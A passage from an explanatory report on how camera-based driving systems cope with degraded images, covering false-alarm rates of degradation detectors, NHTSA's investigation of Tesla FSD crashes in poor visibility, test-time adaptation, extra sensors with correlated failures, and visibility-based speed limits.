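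A detector should also respond to how much a corruption reduces the model's accuracy, rather than to how bad the image looks. Saxena and colleagues found that mild glass blur reduced the accuracy of vision-language models far more than severe darkening did. A detector based on how bad images look to people might stop the car in the dark but let it keep driving with the blur.

False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. Suppose dangerous degradation affects one minute of driving in 1,000, and the detector catches 95% of those minutes but raises an alarm in 1% of normal ones. Over 100,000 minutes, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real. Drivers would probably learn to ignore it. To make even half of its alarms real, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% without missing more dangerous minutes.

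### The US investigation of Tesla

Official records show that software for detecting degraded camera images can fail on public roads. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver-assistance system that a driver must supervise. When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it added software meant to detect degraded images and warn the driver.

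NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne obscurants, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

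Tesla began work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It might not have prevented those three, and it apparently would have made no difference in the other six.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that normally comes before closing a case or seeking a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and will look at six more recent incidents. In July the regulator sent Tesla a long list of further questions. By early December 2026 it had apparently neither closed the case nor obtained a recall.

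These records are good evidence that glare, fog and dust are a hazard for a camera-based system in ordinary use. They don't test augmentation, because they don't show which corruptions Tesla trained on or how the software would have performed with different training. They also don't give a crash rate, because nobody has published how many miles these cars drove in poor visibility with FSD switched on, and NHTSA suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting.

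The July questions are also a useful guide to what a safety case for such a system should contain. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, and the greatest distance at which it can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the system takes, once an obscurity comes into view, to recognise it, warn the driver and disengage. Developers cannot answer any of these questions with an accuracy score on corrupted images.

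### Adapting the model during use

Another option is to let the model adjust to the corruption it meets, which researchers call test-time adaptation. The simplest version changes how the network scales its internal signals. Many networks subtract a typical value μ from each signal z and divide by a typical spread s, both measured during training:

scaled signal = (z − μ) / s

If fog turns every signal z into a·z + b, with a positive, then the mean becomes a·μ + b and the spread becomes a·s. A network that measures both again on recent images gets

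(a·z + b − (a·μ + b)) / (a·s) = (z − μ) / s

which is exactly the value it would have had in clear air.

The earlier row of pixels, with brightness 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7, has a mean of 0.6 and a spread of 0.1, so its scaled values alternate between −1 and +1. The uniform fog halved each brightness and added 0.45, giving 0.70 and 0.80. With the old mean and spread, these become +1 and +2, so the dark pixels now have the value that bright ones had before the fog. Using the new mean of 0.75 and spread of 0.05 restores the original values of −1 and +1.

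The correction is exact only when the corruption changes every pixel in the same way. Real fog is thicker over distant objects, so correcting with a single new mean and spread can't remove it completely. Mud destroys information that rescaling can't restore. The network can also treat a change of scene as a corruption. When a car leaves a forest for a snowy field, the mean brightness rises even in clear air, and correcting for it could remove something the classifier needs.

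Some forms of adaptation also update the network's weights using its own predictions. If the network misclassifies a sign with high confidence, the update can train it on that mistake. Article 15 addresses a related problem by requiring developers of systems that keep learning after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A more basic difficulty for a safety case is that the car may be driving with different weights from the ones the developers tested. They would have to test the adaptation procedure itself over long drives with changing weather, and give the car a way to return to the original weights.

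### Cleaning the lens and adding sensors

Some corruptions can be removed at the source. In its request to Tesla, NHTSA notes that wipers may clear general rain, headlights may deal with darkness, and exposure compensation may help with light shining into the camera. It uses "reduced visibility conditions" only for conditions that the car cannot clear.

A washer can remove mud from a camera lens but cannot clear fog in the air. It also depends on a detector to identify the mud, and the camera may capture no useful images while the washer is running. Dried mud may need several attempts. A developer would need to measure how often cleaning restores enough of the image and how long it takes, and the safety case would have to cover the time before the image is restored.

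Other sensors can help in conditions that cleaning can't fix. The traffic-sign system that combines cameras with laser ranging missed few signs even in fog, but this was partly because it also follows each sign over many frames. Radar can detect a vehicle ahead through fog, but it can't read the word on a sign.

The benefit of a second sensor depends on how often both sensors fail together. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss 1% of obstacles. A safety case that multiplies the two rates would conclude that both miss 0.01% of obstacles, which is correct only if their misses are independent. Dense fog affects both sensors because it blocks the camera's view and scatters laser light. If the scanner misses 20% of the obstacles that the camera misses, both miss 0.2% of obstacles, or 20 times the estimate. Developers therefore have to measure joint failures in conditions that are hard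 for both sensors.

In its Tesla investigation, NHTSA has also asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras. The title alone is weak evidence, and the nine crashes don't show how the same cars would have performed with radar.

### Slowing down and stopping

When the car can't clear the view, it can still limit what it does. The simplest rule is to drive only as fast as the car can stop within the distance it can see. With speed v, reaction time t, braking rate a and visible distance d, the limit is

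v·t + v²/(2a) = d

In fog with 50 metres of visibility, a car that reacts by itself in half a second can drive at up to 78 km/h and still stop in time for an obstacle. If it has to warn a driver who needs three seconds to take over and brake, the limit is 45 km/h. Both figures assume firm braking on a dry road (6 metres per second squared) and a camera that detects the obstacle at the full 50 metres, where only 5% of the object's own colour remains. If the camera can detect it only at 25 metres, a car that relies on the driver would have to stay below about 25 km/h.

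A rule like this handles unlisted corruptions better than augmentation does, because it depends on how far the system can see and not on why the view is poor. But the car has to estimate that distance from the same images. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a similar problem with a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The perception software decides whether a road is suitable, and if it wrongly approves one, the driver may let go of the wheel when the car needs steering.

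The conventional analysis of component failures gave this feature no special safety rating because the driver remains responsible. When Abbaspour and colleagues applied ISO 21448, they found that the same hazard could cause severe injuries and required a separate assessment of the remaining risk. They recommend that the software refuse to switch the feature on when in doubt, and that it check the conditions with more than one kind of sensor.

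Refusing to start a trip is much easier than stopping partway through one. A car that meets sudden fog at 110 km/h covers 50 metres in 1.6 seconds, so it enters the fog before a driver could respond to a warning. If it then brakes hard, the car behind may hit it, and if it stops in its lane, it becomes an obstacle that other drivers can't see. Developers have to test these manoeuvres in fog too, including how reliably the car can find the edge of the road with the same degraded camera.
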